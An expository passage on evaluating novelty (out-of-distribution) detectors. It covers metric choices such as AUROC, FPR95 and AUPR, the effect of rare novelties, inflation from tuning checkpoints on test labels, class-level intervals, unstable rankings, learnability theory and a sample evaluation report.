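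- *Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.* Set the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of familiar inputs, then report the share of new inputs it flags. Setting this threshold takes only familiar data, so a user can do the same.
- *False-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95).* Set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of new inputs, then report the share of familiar inputs it flags. This gives the cost of missing very little, but the threshold depends on labelled new inputs, which a user will not have.
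- *Precision-recall area (AUPR).* Precision is the share of flags that are correct. AUPR averages it over all levels of recall.

FPR95 has two meanings. Zhang and colleagues use the one above in OpenOOD v1.5. Bitterwolf and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues before them, use it to mean the share of new inputs accepted at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is one minus the recall at that rate.

Two hypothetical detectors show how much this matters. Detector A scores 80% of new inputs above every familiar input and the other 20% below every familiar input. Detector B scores every new input above 80% of the familiar inputs and below the other 20%.

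| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 80% | 0% |
| Familiar inputs flagged at 95% detection | 100% | 20% |
| New inputs accepted when 95% of familiar ones are | 20% | 100% |
| AUPR, half the inputs new | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| AUPR, 1% of inputs new | 0.80 | 0.02 |

AUROC does not distinguish method A from method B, and the two versions of FPR95 rank them in opposite orders. B suits someone who must not miss any novel input and can check one in five familiar inputs, but A is better for nearly everyone else.

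### Rare novelties and false alarms

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are new, and that a detector flags 95% of new inputs and 5% of familiar ones. It raises 95 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so only 16% of its flags are correct. In general, if a share π of inputs is new,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

| Share of inputs that are new | Correct flags |
|---|---|
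| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

If the scores of familiar and new inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99 in every row. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that AUROC depends only on how the scores are distributed within each group, not on the size of the groups. This makes it convenient for comparing tests with different mixes of familiar and new inputs, but it doesn't show what share of the flags are false alarms. For half the flags to be correct when 1% of inputs are new, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

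AUPR does depend on how rare new inputs are, and Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026), in *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, report it alongside AUROC because it is more informative when anomalies are rare. But it reflects the share of new inputs in the test, which the evaluator chose, and a detector that scores at random gets an AUPR about equal to that share. An AUPR from a test where half the inputs are new is therefore a poor guide to performance in a clinic where one case in a thousand is new. Reporting recall and the false-alarm rate is safer because readers can then put their own share of new inputs into the formula.

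### Tuning on the new inputs

A novelty no longer counts as unseen once someone has used its label to choose a threshold, a setting or a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from one stage of training). Picking the checkpoint with the best test score inflates the reported score even when all the checkpoints are equally good. If 20 checkpoints all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and the test measures each with an independent standard error of 0.03, the best will score about 0.76 on average. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the gain in practice should be smaller.

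In October 2026, Lu and Yan measured the gain from selecting with test labels on UB-GOLD, the benchmark for unusual graphs. Its detectors train only on normal graphs, but its code kept the checkpoint with the highest AUROC on the test labels. The UB-GOLD paper states that hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) were chosen using test scores and calls its results upper bounds, but it does not mention how checkpoints were selected. Eight of the 14 other code bases that Lu and Yan examined also used test labels to choose checkpoints or hyperparameters.

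They ran the benchmark's 12 detectors on nine datasets, held out a fifth of the normal training graphs, and saved checkpoints throughout each run. They could then apply three rules for choosing a checkpoint from the same run: the one with the best test AUROC, the last one, or the one with the lowest average anomaly score on the held-out normal graphs. Only the first rule uses test labels.

| Comparison | Gain in AUROC points (scale of 100) | 95% interval |
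|---|---|---|
| Best on test labels, against last checkpoint | 5.12 | 3.97 to 6.24 |
| Best on test labels, against choice on normal graphs | 4.13 | 3.32 to 4.79 |
| Best on test labels, against last, with anomalies from another dataset | 9.84 | 6.73 to 13.07 |
| Test-tuned hyperparameters, against the code's defaults | 1.53 | 0.64 to 2.42 |

Every detector gained at least two points on average over both alternatives. Part of this gain could be real, because labels can help find a better checkpoint. To separate that part from the gain due to choosing and scoring on the same graphs, Lu and Yan chose the checkpoint on one half of the test graphs and scored it on the other half, using eight of the datasets. This beat the last checkpoint by 2.86 points. Choosing and scoring on the same half added another 3.64 points, so a little over half of the total gain came from reusing the graphs. When they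 shuffled the test labels, which left nothing to learn, picking the best checkpoint still gained up to 3.80 points.

The leak changed the detectors' scores more than their ranking. SIGNET and CVTGAD had the highest AUROC under every rule, though the order below them varied. The ranking also depended on the measure. Under both label-free rules, a third detector, OCGTL, had the highest AUPR and the lowest FPR95.

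Even a valid AUROC did not show that the detectors recognized unusual structure. Lu and Yan built six kinds of anomaly that changed a graph's structure but not its size, and used them to test the eight detectors they had kept out of their pilot work. The AUROC was 0.60 or lower in 81% of the 48 combinations, while a simple count of small substructures scored at least 0.86 on every kind of anomaly. On one of the benchmark's own datasets, a baseline that used only graph size and density reached an AUROC of 0.99. Evaluators can add a trivial baseline like this to find out whether the test needs a sophisticated detector.

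Hossain and colleagues found that the rule for choosing a checkpoint can also change which detector scores best. They compared three detectors that learn from labelled anomalies of one kind and must find other kinds too. When they chose each detector's checkpoint by its score on the test labels, OUTPOST, which they designed, led on three of seven graphs and NSReg on another three. When they used validation data instead, NSReg led on five and OUTPOST on two. Choosing by the test labels raised OUTPOST's AUROC by 0.045 to 0.080 on three graphs whose "anomalies" were relabelled small classes, but by only 0.002 to 0.014 on three graphs of real fraud. Hossain and colleagues attribute the difference to how the benchmarks were made. The fraud graphs also have no unseen kind of anomaly, so their validation anomalies represent the test better, which may explain part of the difference.

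### What separate validation novelties protect against

Many detectors have settings that need tuning, and OpenOOD reserves separate new classes for this. Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes for the CIFAR tests and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet tests. They also use these images to choose checkpoints.

This stops a developer from tuning a detector to the test classes, but not from tuning it to their source, because the test novelties include the remaining images from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O. A setting that happens to suit the look of those collections will do well in both validation and testing. Lee and Kang's linear classifiers, described earlier, show how easily a model can learn to recognize a collection. Taking the validation novelties from a source that supplies no test images would prevent this problem. The rule also cannot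 prevent developers from trying many methods on the public test and publishing the one that scores best.

### Averaging over classes

Suppose a test has 300 images from an easy new class and 20 from a hard one, and a detector misses 10% of the easy images and 90% of the hard ones. Pooling all the images gives a miss rate of 15%, while averaging the two classes' rates gives 50%. The pooled rate applies when new inputs arrive in the same proportions as in the test set, but those proportions usually reflect how many images of each class were easy to collect.

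NINCO's published results are averages over its 64 classes. *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.ninco*, from the pytorch-ood software library, notes that pooling the images gives slightly different results. The pooled AUROC is an average of the class AUROCs weighted by class size, as in full-spectrum testing. AUPR has no such simple relation, so an evaluator has to compute the pooled and class-averaged values separately.

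Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every class to expose failures like the one on fur seals. In their tests on one vision transformer, using the highest raw class score worked better on average than using the highest softmax probability, but mainly because of the easier classes. The two methods were about equal on the hard ones. They also leave NINCO's synthetic images out of the average, and suggest counting a detector as failing on a type of synthetic image if it accepts more than 10% of the images of that type.

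### Intervals over classes

A model's successes and failures tend to be correlated within a class, so a thousand pictures of the same fur seal are closer to one observation than to a thousand. The sample size for a claim about new classes is therefore the number of classes.

A hypothetical classifier is trained on 30 leaf diseases and tested on ten others, with 500 photographs of each. Two detectors each use a threshold that flags 5% of photographs of familiar diseases. The table gives the percentage of photographs of each new disease that each detector flags.

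| Held-out disease | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 95 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 60 | 35 | 10 | 71.0 |
| Highest softmax probability | 90 | 88 | 84 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 72 | 50 | 40 | 15 | 67.4 |
| Difference | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 10 | −5 | −5 | 3.6 |

The 95% interval for Mahalanobis distance is 70% to 72% if we treat the 5,000 photographs as independent, but 51% to 91% if we treat the ten diseases as the sample. The wider interval is a much better indication of how the method would do on an eleventh disease.

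Comparing the detectors disease by disease removes most of this spread, since both score lower on the same diseases. The interval for the difference is −0.1 to 7.3 points, so Mahalanobis distance is probably better on average, but ten diseases are not quite enough to be sure. Mahalanobis distance is worse on the two hardest diseases.

Lu and Yan apply the same principle to datasets. They draw nine datasets at random from their nine, with repeats allowed, recompute the average gain, and do this 4,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. An evaluator can resample held-out classes the same way, although with very few classes the interval tends to be too narrow.

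Results also vary between training runs. Hossain and colleagues used ten runs per method because, with five, their paired significance test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 even if one method wins every run. But more runs do not make up for having few classes. All these intervals also treat the classes as a random sample of possible novelties, which they never are. Bitterwolf and colleagues say that nobody can sample at random from everything a classifier might encounter.

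### Rankings that change with the test set

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared four detectors on 16 pairings of familiar and new image datasets. No detector beat any other on all 16. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, on 12 pairings, but on only three with a tenth of the familiar training data.

They also built two small datasets of points on a plane to show why. In one, the new points lie far from both known classes and far from the boundary between them. A linear classifier is more confident about these points than about the familiar ones, so its softmax score has an AUROC of 0, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the other, the new points lie close to the boundary, next to a few stray familiar points. The AUROC is then 1 for softmax and 0.325 for distance. Each method relies on an assumption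 about where new inputs fall, and the test set determines whether that assumption holds.

Zhang and colleagues also found no overall winner in the newer OpenOOD v1.5. *RankOOD* (2025) includes a comparison with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. In it, MDSEns, a form of Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers of the network, scored 0.98 on handwritten digits but 0.44 on CIFAR-10, which is below chance. The highest softmax probability scored 0.76 on digits and 0.78 on CIFAR-10, so a test on digits alone would have made MDSEns look far better.

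### What familiar data alone can teach

Learning theory gives reasons to doubt that a better algorithm will eventually win everywhere. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) consider an algorithm that is trained only on familiar examples and then tested on a mixture of familiar and new inputs. They call detection learnable for a given set of possible situations if one algorithm gets close to the lowest achievable error in all of them as its training sample grows.

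They prove that detection is not learnable if the collection includes every possible situation, because some inputs could be either familiar or new. The best decision about such an input depends on how common new inputs are, which familiar examples don't show. AUROC does not depend on how common new inputs are, but the 2024 paper proves a similar impossibility for it.

Ruling out overlap does not solve the problem, because any finite sample leaves gaps between examples where new inputs might lie. Fang and colleagues proved that learning to detect new inputs is impossible in this case for detectors drawn from a family of limited flexibility. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed that restriction and disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper about when detection would be learnable. They also showed that, if a share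 α of inputs is new, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every situation without overlap. With 1% new inputs, this bound is 0.99%, compared with an error of 1% for a program that never flags anything.

Their main contribution is more hopeful. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every situation in the collection, from non-uniform learnability, where some finite sample is always enough but nobody can know its size in advance.

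| Assumption, besides no overlap | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| New inputs lie more than a known distance from the familiar region | Yes | If the region's size has a known limit |
| Familiar (or new) inputs have a density of known smoothness | Yes | If the region's size has a known limit |
| The familiar region is convex (no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
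| The region is convex and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

An example with single numbers illustrates the second row. Suppose that familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that new inputs are always more than 0.1 away from that range. A detector that accepts anything within 0.1 of a training example and flags the rest will never accept a new input. If the range is divided into ten pieces of length 0.1, one training example in a piece is enough for the detector to accept everything in that piece. With 1,000 examples, the expected share of familiar inputs in pieces without an example is below 0.4%, whatever their distribution. If the familiar range could be any length, there would be no limit on the number of pieces or on the number of examples needed.

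These are worst-case results, so they do not predict that a particular detector will fail on foxes. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties, such as a wide gap between familiar and new inputs. If so, a method's success may not carry over to novelties without those properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work universally. A result such as "detects 71% of novel inputs" is therefore incomplete without a description of the novelties tested.

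### A sample report

Lu and Yan ask authors to state which data they used to choose hyperparameters, checkpoints and the direction of the score, to mark any result that relied on test labels as an upper bound, and to report every training run. For the imaginary leaf-disease test, a statement along these lines would be enough:

> The classifier identifies 30 leaf diseases. Before training, a plant pathologist chose ten other diseases as new. The evaluators searched the training records and the fit set for these ten and found none, and the network started from random weights. All photographs come from the same farms and cameras. The detector treats a photograph as more novel the higher its Mahalanobis distance on last-layer features. The evaluators used the last checkpoint and the published default settings, and they set the threshold to flag 5% of 3,000 familiar validation photographs. No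 photograph of a new disease influenced these choices. The detector flagged 71% of photographs of new diseases, averaged over diseases (95% interval over the ten diseases: 51% to 91%), with 95% flagged for the easiest disease and 10% for the hardest. The attached table lists all ten, with 500 photographs each. The detector also flagged 5% of 6,000 familiar test photographs. AUROC averaged 0.91 and ranged from 0.60 to 0.99. All figures are means over five training runs, and the attached file gives each run. Using the highest softmax probability instead flagged 67% of photographs of new diseases at the same false-alarm rate. The difference, paired by disease, is 3.6 points (95% interval: −0.1 to 7.3). If 1% of photographs show a new disease and the detector's rates hold, about one flag in eight will be correct. The results concern these ten diseases. The evaluators did not test new crops, farms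 or cameras, or changes in how common the known diseases are.
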